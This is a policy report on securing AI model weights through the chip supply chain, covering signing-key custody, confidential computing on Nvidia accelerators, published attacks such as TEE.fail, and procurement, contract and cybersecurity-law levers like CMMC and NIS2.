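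The custodians of a signing key approve a file's fingerprint and cannot read all the code behind it. They would sign malicious firmware if a compromised build system had produced it, so shared control of the key protects against malicious firmware only if the build system is also trustworthy. The designer should also log every signature and compare the log with its list of releases, because a signature that matches no release suggests misuse.

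Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations inside an AI laboratory, especially those involving weights or the keys that protect them. They also want accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but their draft has no specific clause on how the manufacturer must guard its signing key. A laboratory could therefore comply with every clause and still depend on a key that Nvidia protects by its own rules. The draft calls for continuous assessment of suppliers, which a laboratory could use to ask for evidence that more than one person must approve any use of the key.

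The draft is more specific about staff. It calls for screening people with access to hardware development environments and places outside developers on the same five sensitivity levels as the laboratory's own employees. Screening is repeated every 13 to 18 months, depending on the level, and people at level 3 or above must report foreign contacts. A designer with thousands of engineers in several countries could probably apply these rules to a small group, such as the key custodians, but probably not to everyone who works on a chip.

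### From encrypted file to computation

The SL5 draft would have purchase contracts specify six hardware features: a root of trust with a built-in identity, checks on firmware and other code, memory isolation, encrypted links between accelerators, attestation, and tamper protection. These features would matter, for example, if a laboratory wanted to load encrypted weights onto a new server whose operating system a state attacker already controlled.

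When the server starts, the accelerator checks the signature on its firmware using keys the manufacturer embedded in the hardware. An attacker therefore cannot substitute other firmware, even with full control of the server. Most of the later protections depend on this check, because firmware operates them.

The accelerator records a fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded. Its root of trust signs this record with the chip's identity key, which is kept in storage that the server cannot read. The laboratory then verifies the signature from another machine. Without this attestation, an attacker could present a fake accelerator, or a real one running the wrong firmware, and receive the model's weights.

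The laboratory now sends the weights through the server in encrypted form, so the attacker cannot read them. Before decrypting them, the accelerator must block the server's access to the memory that will hold them. If it decrypted first, the server could briefly read the weights. Under the draft, the accelerator controls the block, and even the server's administrator cannot lift it.

A large model runs on many accelerators, which constantly exchange data. Encrypting the links between them stops a device attached to the wiring from reading that data. The accelerators also authenticate one another directly, so a compromised server cannot introduce a fake accelerator.

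Tamper protection has to cover the computing cores and memory as well as the root of trust, because the circuits compute with unencrypted weights. The chip might, for example, erase its secrets when it detects that someone is opening it, but Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment.

Every program that runs on the accelerator must also carry a valid signature, but permitted operations that are harmless individually could still export the weights when combined. For example, one might copy a block of memory and another might send results to the server. The firmware could enforce an approved order of operations, as it does in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the server's main processor from the parts a user has to trust. Alternatively, a laboratory could merge the operations into larger programs and verify that these leak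 nothing, alone or in combination. It could do that without the chip designer's help, but the software would be more complicated.

When the computation ends, the accelerator encrypts the results before it gives the server access to them.

### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper accelerators and kept it in the Blackwell generation. Both rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the server's main processor. A TEE separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a processor maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

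*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), largely supports the SL5 draft's claim that Blackwell depends on the processor's TEE for memory isolation and code verification. According to the paper, the system relies on a processor with either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the two companies' versions of a TEE. However, the accelerator checks its own boot firmware for Nvidia's signature and keeps the server's management controller from accessing customers' data.

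The accelerator begins to depend on the main processor's security after start-up, when driver software in a protected virtual machine on the processor agrees encryption keys with the accelerator and sends it work. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the keys for decrypting a model can also go to that virtual machine. An attacker who broke the processor's protection might therefore get the weights before they reached the accelerator.

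Normally the accelerator cannot read the virtual machine's memory directly. The driver puts encrypted data in a shared memory area called a bounce buffer, and the accelerator copies the data and decrypts it internally. The encryption combines the key with a number that changes for every message, so identical messages look different in transit, and a message that an attacker records and resends is rejected. Blackwell can also use a faster direct link that avoids the extra copying, if the processor and any switch in between support it.

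| Feature | SL5 draft | Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in identity key | Required | Yes |
| Signed boot firmware | Required | Yes |
| Control of other programs | The accelerator checks a signature on each one | Depends on the processor's TEE |
| Memory isolation | The accelerator controls it | Depends on the processor's TEE |
| Links between accelerators | Encrypted | Unencrypted on eight-accelerator Hopper servers, encrypted for up to eight Blackwells |
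| Attestation | Continuous | Usually once, at start-up |
| Physical attacks | Protection wherever weights are unencrypted | Basic attacks only |

A check at start-up cannot detect later tampering with the server. In the process Nvidia describes, the company's own online service compares the chip's evidence with a list of known good versions. The designer also has to protect that service, because an attacker who altered the list could make bad evidence look acceptable.

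Nvidia left link encryption out of its eight-accelerator Hopper servers to improve performance. Blackwell restores it, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack. Rack-wide protection matters for models and training runs that need more than eight accelerators.

On Nvidia's figures, cost is now a weak excuse for leaving confidential computing off. Turning it on reduced the throughput of an open model with 397 billion parameters by between 1.0% and 7.5% on Blackwell Ultra accelerators. A developer with $1 billion of such servers would need about $81 million of extra hardware to make up a 7.5% loss. Nvidia tested only inference on one model, so the loss during training could be different.

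Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from Nvidia's threat model but list protection against basic ones as a goal, so the draft's remark that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is too broad. Their examples of basic attacks use devices attached to the PCIe connection or to the server's memory, and one such device caused trouble two months after the white paper was updated.

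### TEE.fail and related attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an attacker with less than $1,000 of equipment can defeat the processor protections Nvidia relies on. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes their interposer, a small device built with second-hand parts that fits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the encrypted data passing through. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

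The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled result. An observer can recognise repeated values and gradually infer a secret from the pattern. Intel's earlier version for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the safeguard to protect up to a terabyte.

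Researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's checks still rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could sign false reports for any machine. Without breaking the accelerator, they also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI software that appeared protected but was not. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

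Two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used interposers. They worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the two earlier methods as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors.

Intel answered that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* repeats this reason for another attack that requires access to the motherboard. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how its existing processors encrypt memory, so a real fix requires new hardware.

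Vendors sometimes fix flaws that their threat models exclude. In December 2025, AMD released updates against a different attack that needs physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places the attack outside the company's threat model. AMD could correct this flaw with new firmware.

The exclusions leave a gap between suppliers. Nvidia aims to stop devices on the memory bus from leaking data, but it relies on processors whose makers do not promise to prevent this. A customer who read only Nvidia's white paper could easily believe that the server was protected against this attack. A contract should therefore name the attacks that the complete server must resist, rather than treat the accelerator separately.

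The fall in price from $170,000 to $1,000 makes little difference to theft by a state attacker with a budget of millions. Physical access is harder to get than the money. If the server is in a laboratory's own guarded building, the attacker needs a corrupt technician or a chance to alter the server before delivery. If the building is rented, the landlord's staff may already have access. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to specific processors that the customer knows are in secure places.

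Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that researchers presented in 2026, gives a malicious cloud host full access to protected memory and lets it forge attestation reports. The attack requires no physical access and worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, so guards would not have helped. Fabricked is arguably worse than TEE.fail for an AI developer that relies on a vulnerable processor, because an intruder who took over the host remotely might be able to use it.

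This supports the draft's requirement that the accelerator protect itself. If a laboratory sent the decryption key straight to the accelerator, an attacker could not obtain the weights with only a false report from the main processor. An accelerator's fast memory also sits in the same package as its computing cores, so it is harder to insert a device between them than under a removable memory module. The accelerator would still need protection against more elaborate physical attacks.

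### Google, Amazon and AMD

AMD's SEV-SNP is a feature of its processors, not its accelerators, so an AMD accelerator does not have the features in the SL5 draft just because it is installed alongside an AMD processor.

Google and Amazon mostly rent out their accelerators from their own data centres. Google uses a security chip called Titan to check its servers' firmware, and in 2025 it announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on TPUs in a protected environment. Amazon's servers use Nitro, dedicated hardware that handles networking and storage. Amazon says its staff have no way to log in to a customer's machine on these servers.

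An AI developer that rents these accelerators has to trust one company both to design the chip and to run the building, so it loses part of the separation that Schneier describes. It also cannot normally take a chip away for testing. But Google and Amazon control the whole server, so they can correct a mismatch like the one between Nvidia and the processor makers without negotiating with anyone.

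### Outside review and open designs

Outsiders have had to work out much of Nvidia's system for themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) identifies only one open-source component, a part of the driver that runs on the server, and offers reasoned guesses about parts its experiments could not reach. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. Both teams reported security findings to Nvidia, which shows that outside scrutiny is useful even without the source code.

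The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E., in which a manufacturer lets an approved security company examine its source code. The reviewer issues a short report with a fingerprint of the version it examined, and a buyer can compare it with the fingerprint in a device's attestation. This gives the buyer some assurance without requiring the manufacturer to publish its code.

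A review of this kind would partly meet RAND's expectation of a source-code audit at SL4. Its main weakness is that firmware changes often, and a report on one version provides little information about the next. Reviewers are also better at finding honest mistakes than flaws that a skilled attacker has disguised as mistakes.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that designers can build into their own chips. Anyone can study the circuits and code that check firmware and protect the chip's identity. Caliptra can check a signature from the chip's owner as well as the designer's. If an AI laboratory used this option, a thief with only the designer's signing key could not install malicious firmware on the parts it covers.

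This would help with the custody problem that the SL5 draft leaves open. But Caliptra does not isolate an accelerator's memory or encrypt its links, so a designer has to build those features separately. Publishing a design also cannot prove that the foundry manufactured it faithfully.

### Testing a sample before acceptance

The sample tests that Thiergart and colleagues propose cover memory isolation, firmware checks and attestation, which must produce valid proofs. A handful of chips can be enough for these tests because a design mistake in memory isolation would be present in every chip of that model. Finding a few individually altered chips, by contrast, takes a very large sample. A laboratory could start with early samples from the designer, when there may still be time to correct a mistake.

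The three tests confirm that the features work under ordinary conditions. The Intel server in the TEE.fail study would have passed an attestation test, because its attestation was genuine until the researchers extracted the key. A buyer worried about state attackers should also hire specialists to try to extract keys from a few chips with physical tools. This might ruin the chips, but ten chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $300,000, a small fraction of the price of a large order.

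### A secure weight module

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which areas of AI security deserved the most attention. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" ranked eighth. The module would be specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects model weights from theft or misuse.

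The closest existing device to a secure weight module is the hardware security module, which lets staff use a signing key without being able to copy it. A secure weight module would ideally do the same for a model, but the model's scale makes this much harder. A signing key is tiny and needs little computation, so it fits in a small sealed box, whereas a leading model can take up terabytes and run on many accelerators, all of which need parts of the weights unencrypted.

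A module that only stored weights would have to release them whenever the model ran, so it would protect them mainly while they were not in use. Protecting them during use would require sealing the accelerators and their memory inside the module too. Engineers would then have to power and cool the module, and technicians would have to replace broken parts without gaining access to the weights. Alternatively, designers could give each accelerator its own tamper protection and encrypted links, so that a group of them worked as one module. This would amount to meeting the hardware requirements in the SL5 draft, and it seems more practical because operators could keep using ordinary racks.

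### Deciding before tapeout

The designer has to include most of these features before tapeout, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop. They want laboratories to state their requirements while the designer is still planning the chip's architecture, because a buyer cannot influence a product plan after the fact. Link encryption, for example, uses chip area and power and affects how fast data can move, so engineers cannot simply add it to a finished layout.

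If a designer needs two years to take an agreed feature to tapeout and another year to manufacture, test and install the chips, a feature agreed in January 2027 would reach data centres in January 2030. That is just after the period in which the SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be ready. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

Security fixes can face the same delay, as Intel's memory encryption did. A designer that cannot finish everything should therefore prioritize features that depend on circuits, such as memory isolation, link encryption, protected key storage, tamper sensors and a way to replace signing keys. It can improve some other features later through firmware, including how often a chip repeats its attestation.

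## Duties imposed through contracts, public purchasing and subsidies

Nearly all the security standards described so far are voluntary. A chip company follows one if it expects to benefit, or if somebody it depends on requires it. Customers can require it through contracts, and governments can make it a condition of buying chips or subsidising factories.

### Why suppliers may spend too little

If someone steals a chip designer's signing key, the designer has to repair its systems and reassure its customers. If the thief then uses the key to steal an AI model, the developer loses the model and the public is exposed to any harm the thief does with it. The designer therefore has less reason to prevent the theft than the developer and the public do.

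In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that a foreign power could plant backdoors for use in a war without affecting an AI company's profits in peacetime. He also describes a race to the bottom, in which an AI company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. The first point applies equally to chip suppliers. The second applies less to TSMC, which has few rivals in making the most advanced chips, than to server assemblers, which compete for the same orders.

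Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each year of breaching a supplier, which would cost the supplier $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. A security measure that halves this chance costs $20 million a year. On average, it saves the supplier $5 million a year and everyone else $50 million, so the supplier has no financial reason to buy it even though the total savings exceed the cost. These numbers are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever most of the harm falls on others.

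Suppliers can argue that they already have strong commercial reasons to defend themselves. TSMC's business depends on its process recipes, and its own monitoring caught the engineers who leaked them. Nvidia would lose sales if customers stopped trusting its chips. Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, and chip companies surely do too.

But those incentives mostly lead a supplier to protect things whose loss would hurt the supplier itself. They give it less reason to keep records that would prove a chip unaltered, or to patch accelerators it sold years ago. Concern for its reputation also does little to motivate a supplier if nobody could trace a stolen model back to it.

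An AI developer can pay a supplier for extra protection or refuse to buy without it. But neither bears the public's share of the harm from a security failure, so even a perfect contract between them could leave security too weak.

### One requirement passed down the chain

Contracts between AI developers and chip companies are mostly confidential, so this example of flow-down is hypothetical. Suppose a developer wants to know within 72 hours about any intrusion that could affect the machines running its models. The Pentagon already uses this time limit for cyber incidents in its contracts, according to *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

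The developer first asks its cloud provider for a cybersecurity clause, and the provider will probably agree if the developer rents enough computing power. The provider then adds the clause to its contracts with server assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta, which have good reason to accept because they compete for these orders.

Nvidia is harder to persuade, because an assembler needs Nvidia's accelerators more than Nvidia needs any one assembler. The cloud provider would probably have to negotiate with Nvidia directly. Nvidia might agree to report intrusions into its firmware systems but resist a clause covering every infected laptop.

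Nvidia would then have to ask TSMC to agree by contract to report intrusions into the systems that hold Nvidia's chip layouts. Nvidia is a very large customer, but it has almost nowhere else to get its leading chips made. When capacity is short, TSMC can refuse and sell the same wafers to another customer. TSMC can demand a great deal from most equipment makers, but much less from ASML, the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

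Even if everyone agreed, the warning could arrive late. It would go from the equipment maker to TSMC, then to Nvidia, the cloud provider and finally the developer, with a different contract governing each of the four steps. If each firm took the full 72 hours to pass it on, it would reach the developer after 12 days. The developer could ask for direct notice instead, but an equipment maker rarely knows which developers use the chips its machines help to make.

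Contracts are also harder to enforce further down the supply chain. The developer can usually sue only the firm it has a contract with, and a small supplier could not cover the loss of a stolen model. The developer would do better to ask for the right to inspect a supplier or to stop buying from it than to rely on compensation.

A contract's definition of who must comply can exclude chip companies. In September 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, issued a clause for purchases of large language models. Contractors must pass certain requirements down to subcontractors that handle government data, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Nvidia and TSMC normally handle none of that data when they supply chips, so the clause would rarely apply to them.

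A requirement that a large buyer has passed down to its suppliers can outlast the rule behind it. After the Pentagon paused part of its contractor security programme in July 2026, only 23.3% of main contractors in one survey were relaxing that part for their subcontractors, and 39.5% were undecided. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* attributes the survey to Redspin, which assesses contractors and so benefits if they continue with the programme.

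A buyer with too little bargaining power can join with other buyers. If several AI laboratories and cloud companies asked Nvidia for the same hardware features, as the SL5 draft envisages, Nvidia could spread the cost over more orders. Buyers can also pay for a feature or commit early to large orders, which may persuade even a foundry with no spare capacity to agree.

### TSMC's condition for equipment makers

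TSMC has shown that a powerful buyer can impose security requirements on suppliers much more easily. In September 2023, it began requiring an E187 checklist for manufacturing equipment that can connect to the internet, according to Cho's *Expanding on Taiwan's SEMI E187 Development*. SEMI had published the standard, which TSMC helped to write, 20 months earlier. Cho, who helped to lead the writing of the standard, credits TSMC with prompting similar action elsewhere in the industry.

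An equipment maker that wants to sell to TSMC, the largest foundry, has little choice but to comply, and once it has redesigned a machine for TSMC, it can sell the same version to others. Supply-chain audits may also have had a wider effect. According to *Taiwan manufacturers advance OT security under supply chain pressure* (Jing, 2026), Taiwanese manufacturers are generally ahead of other industries in securing factory systems because their international customers audit them.

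TSMC was trying to prevent a repeat of the 2018 virus that stopped its own factories, so it did not need a customer or a government to make it act. Its purchase condition is therefore good evidence that a dominant buyer can set a rule for its suppliers, but weak evidence that such a buyer would do the same to protect an AI developer's weights.

Cho acknowledges that the checklist does not set distinct requirements for machines of different size and complexity, and that it defines risk inconsistently. SEMI's Taiwanese groups began work on a second version. They discussed firewalls inside machines and a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that a buyer can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the program.

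### Section 5949 and Chinese chips

Some purchasing rules concern where a chip comes from rather than how its maker protects it. Section 5949 of the US defence authorisation act for 2023 targets the Chinese foundry SMIC and the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. According to an article in the National Law Review, federal procurement officials proposed a rule to implement the section on 17 February 2026, and the rule would take effect on 23 December 2027.

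Part A of the section bars federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips from these companies. Part B, which covers critical systems, extends the ban to products that use other products containing the chips. For example, an agency could not buy a ground station for a critical system if the station controlled a drone with a CXMT memory chip, even if the station itself had none.

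The proposed rule covers off-the-shelf products and purchases of any size. Sellers must make a "reasonable inquiry" into the source of their chips, certify that they have done so and pass the rule down to every subcontractor. They may rely on a supplier's certificate unless they have reason to doubt it. A contractor that discovers a banned chip must tell the government within 72 hours to qualify for protection from liability, although Congress had allowed 60 days. It must also tell any non-government customers that bought affected products from it. Commercial products with no viable alternative get an extra year.

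Buyers could learn more from these inquiries about who made the parts in a server, but nothing about how well those firms protect themselves. The ban would exclude a server with YMTC storage chips even if YMTC had excellent security, and would allow one with an Nvidia accelerator made by TSMC even if Nvidia kept its signing key on an office laptop. The ban may still reduce the risk that a Chinese supplier will tamper with a product on its government's orders, but it does not address the risk that Chinese intruders will break into a Taiwanese or American supplier.

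### Section 1513 and AI suppliers

Congress came closer to setting security practices in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and then to change its contract rules so that suppliers must follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text.

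The framework must cover insiders, tampering, theft and supply-chain risks such as counterfeit parts. Security must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, and the most capable AI systems take priority. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence and military command. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of this security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

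These duties will fall on firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. They could cover OpenAI or a cloud company, but they would not cover Nvidia just for selling those firms accelerators, nor would they cover TSMC or ASML. The law explicitly protects model weights but does not mention chips. However, its definition of an AI system includes "all associated components", so the Pentagon could use the supply-chain part of the framework to make AI companies demand more security from their chip suppliers.

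Section 1513 does not yet require any supplier to adopt specific security measures. It sets a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress update to Congress but none for the framework itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). By late 2026 there was no public sign of the framework, the update or a draft contract rule.

Congress wanted the section 1513 framework to extend existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Congress called for a framework like CMMC in the defence act for 2020, but CMMC did not begin to appear in contracts until November 2025. If the section 1513 framework took as long, AI suppliers would face their first requirements in late 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be ready.

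### CMMC and its suspension

The Pentagon created CMMC because it could not rely on contractors to do what they had promised. Its inspector general found in 2019 that companies were not consistently carrying out the security measures in their contracts. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes a system with three levels. The Department of War has since stopped requiring the outside checks:

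| Level | Information to protect | Security requirements | Check in the original design | Check since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | Every three years, by an outside assessor if the information is defence-related | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessment every three years | Suspended |

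Senior managers must also confirm every year that the company still complies. Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to counter persistent, sophisticated attackers, so it would be the most useful model for protection against attacks by states.

CMMC sets a narrow enterprise security duty that covers only information a company receives from the government or creates for it. GAO notes that the definition of sensitive unclassified information excludes a company's own information that has no such connection to the government. The definition would therefore exclude the signing key for Nvidia's commercial accelerators and TSMC's recipes for making them. A scheme for AI chips could copy CMMC's levels and checks but would need its own list of things to protect.

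Extending the rules to all federal agencies would not close this gap. A June 2026 proposal would apply similar requirements to every contract involving sensitive unclassified information, but it exempts contracts for off-the-shelf items, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026). A standard accelerator would presumably count as off-the-shelf.

The Pentagon suspended the outside assessments on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start requiring them widely. In *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Department of War, 2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses and a shortage of assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were only about 100 outside assessors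 and that experts thought the programme needed thousands. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for such a shortage.

The Pentagon's review received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many of the responses came from contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments, so the result is not a neutral judgment of the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the review team had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

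Published cost figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $4,042 to $117,768 | One assessment, depending on the type | Pentagon estimate from 2021 |
| $155,204 a year | Average spending on compliance with Pentagon security rules | Survey of 302 contractors, 2026 |
| Just under $200,000 | Preparation, outside assessment and repairs for a firm of five people | A quotation the firm received |
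| Nearly $600,000 | Compliance costs for some individual small businesses | US Small Business Administration |

The assessment can cost less than the security improvements needed to meet the requirements. A company with poor security has to pay for those improvements whoever does the checking, so dropping the outside assessor saves less than the highest figures suggest, unless the company planned to ignore the requirements.

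### Self-declaration and outside assessment

Self-declaration is cheap, and a company knows its own network better than an outside assessor does, but it also has a reason to score itself generously. In a 2026 survey, American defence contractors reported an average score of 51 out of 110, up from 33 a year earlier. Yet the share who were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89% to 65% (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*).

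CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells compliance services and benefits from such doubts. Researchers questioned the contractors in May, two months before the suspension, so it cannot explain the fall in confidence. Companies may have examined their own answers more closely because outside assessments were approaching, in which case the prospect of a check was already helping.

The US government can also punish false declarations under the False Claims Act. A contractor that recklessly gives a false certificate may have to pay three times the government's loss, and employees who report it can receive a share of the payment. In November 2026, the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate assessments. The government did not allege a particular breach, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims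 Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

This threat probably deters some lies, but it works slowly. The allegations against the ILC companies went back to January 2018, and a state attacker could have used such weaknesses for years. The act covers only claims on government money, so an AI developer deceived by a private supplier would have to rely on its contract.

An outside assessor is more likely to notice a missing control or an outdated document. But an assessor who visits every three years learns little about the months in between, and one who works from a fixed list of controls may not notice a patient spy. Davies herself wants CMMC to depend less on checks at a single point in time. For the few systems that matter most to AI developers, such as those that sign firmware, a buyer could combine an outside assessment with surprise visits and simulated attacks. Nvidia could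 afford this, and because there are so few of these systems, a shortage of assessors should matter less.

### SEMI's shared assessment

The chip industry's Standardized Semiconductor Cyber Assessment, which SEMI released in August 2025, is closer to a supported self-declaration. It covers resilience to attacks, protection of intellectual property and product security, according to SEMI's announcement, *New* (Padmanabhan, 2025). It therefore includes both enterprise and product duties, whereas E187 covers only the machine.

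The questionnaire has 165 questions, grouped under the six functions of NIST's framework, according to Consilien's *How to Pass a Semiconductor Supply Chain Security Assessment*. Consilien, which helps companies prepare for the assessment, says chipmakers and equipment makers used to send suppliers questionnaires in their own formats. Weber's *SEMI SMCC Releases Standardized Semiconductor Cyber Assessment* describes the new questionnaire as a common process for chipmakers and their equipment and software suppliers.

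The assessment places a supplier on one of five maturity levels, and the supplier can share the result with several customers, as Weber explains elsewhere. If a pump supplier has ten customers and each questionnaire takes a week to answer, a shared assessment could save it up to nine weeks of work. But all ten customers would then rely on the same answers, so a mistake that one customer's own questions might have exposed could mislead them all.

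The result is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and in January SEMI (2026) had not yet decided what evidence suppliers must provide. A written password policy, for example, shows only that a company has a rule, while system settings and login records can show that staff follow it. Maturity levels have a similar weakness. They reward orderly procedures, but a company can follow its procedures faithfully and still be unable to stop a state attacker.

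### The burden on small suppliers

Lyndon Lattie, who owns the five-person company in the cost table, told a congressional hearing in November 2026 that he had been quoted just under $200,000. That is about $40,000 per employee. Larger companies can spread the same fixed costs over far more sales, so a uniform requirement tends to favour them.

At the same hearing, Allison Giddens, co-owner of a small manufacturer, warned that strict rules could drive out specialists in work such as heat treatment. Their customers cannot remove the sensitive details from a drawing because the specialists need them, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. A chip factory faces a similar risk if its only qualified supplier of a chemical or valve decides certification costs too much.

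Not every contractor finds the cost excessive. In the CyberSheath survey, 53% said their compliance budgets were about right, 24% said they were more than enough, and 90% supported a legal minimum for security. However, the survey included large contractors and would have excluded companies that had already left the defence market.

Small firms should not be exempted entirely, because attackers often target them to get into larger ones. A better approach is to give them less to protect. Lattie and another witness proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without storing them on their own computers. A foundry could do the same with machine drawings, and it could give a repair company access to one machine instead of the whole factory network. The small firm would still need basic security, but a break-in there would expose much less.

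### Conditions attached to chip subsidies

A government can use a subsidy both to require better security and to help pay for it. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 finances American chip factories, including up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's plants in Arizona. The law requires applicants to have policies against counterfeit chips and a plan for supply-chain security risks, including risks to confidentiality and integrity. It also limits recipients' expansion of advanced production in China for ten years.

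The required plan could cover a foundry's cybersecurity, but the law leaves the details open and sets no minimum comparable to E187's limit on vulnerabilities. The detailed award agreements are largely confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether TSMC has promised anything more specific about protecting its customers' layouts.

Japan subsidises TSMC's factory in Kumamoto and the new chipmaker Rapidus, among others. Companies that receive support for advanced factories must commit to keep producing for at least ten years and to guard against technology leaks. These conditions mainly protect Japan's supply of chips and its industrial secrets. The economy ministry pays the subsidies and also wrote the voluntary 2025 guidelines on factory security, so it could make following them a condition of future subsidies.

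Governments have the most influence over a subsidised company before they pay the last instalment. Afterwards they can threaten to reclaim the money, but a government that badly wants a factory will hesitate to punish its owner over a missed security target. Subsidy conditions may also cover only the subsidised site. Better security at TSMC's Arizona site would not protect an accelerator made in Taiwan unless the company applied the same rules at both. Manufacturing subsidies give governments little influence over Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, so they are a poor way to protect its signing keys.

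## Duties imposed by cybersecurity law

A statute can bind a chip company even when no customer or subsidy programme has much leverage over it. Legislators can regulate the company itself, which creates an enterprise security duty, or regulate what it sells, which creates a product security duty. The European Union regulates companies through the *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), known as NIS2, and products through the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024).

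### Which chip companies NIS2 covers

NIS2 applies to medium-sized and large organisations that operate in the EU in certain sectors. These sectors include the manufacture of electronic products, which covers chips, and the manufacture of machinery, which covers chipmaking equipment. The directive therefore applies to ASML and to foundries with factories in Europe, such as GlobalFoundries in Dresden.

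The EU's NIS2 directive does not cover TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because it places a manufacturer under the authority of the member state where it is established. Most leading AI accelerators come from these factories.

It is less clear whether the directive covers Nvidia, because it applies to companies that manufacture electronics and has no rule for classifying one that designs chips and pays others to make them. Even if a national regulator decided that Nvidia's European subsidiaries were covered, the directive's duties might not extend to the systems that sign Nvidia's firmware, which are probably elsewhere.

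Cybersecurity law can also affect Nvidia through its customers. NIS2 covers cloud companies, which must consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier and how securely that supplier develops its products. A cloud company that buys accelerators from Nvidia would have to ask about Nvidia's security. If it bought finished servers from Foxconn, Foxconn would be the direct supplier, and the duty would not extend to Nvidia, which holds the signing key.

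### What NIS2 requires

Companies must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures in ten areas, including access control, staff security, encryption, backups, supply-chain security and incident handling. Senior management must approve and oversee the measures and attend training, and can be held liable for failures. For ASML, the measures could include strong authentication for service engineers and limits on who may open machine designs.

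When judging what is "proportionate", a regulator must consider cost, company size, the likelihood of an incident and how much it would harm society. The regulator therefore has grounds to expect more from ASML than from a maker of garden tools, although both may fall under the same heading. But the directive does not define how much security is enough, and a company could argue in good faith that having to stop a foreign intelligence service would be disproportionate.

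Manufacturers normally belong to the directive's lower tier of "important" entities, whatever their size. Regulators inspect them only after receiving evidence of a problem. Large cloud companies belong to the upper tier of "essential" entities, which regulators can check at random. A member state can move a manufacturer into the upper tier if, for example, disruption to its operations could pose a systemic risk. ASML looks like an obvious candidate.

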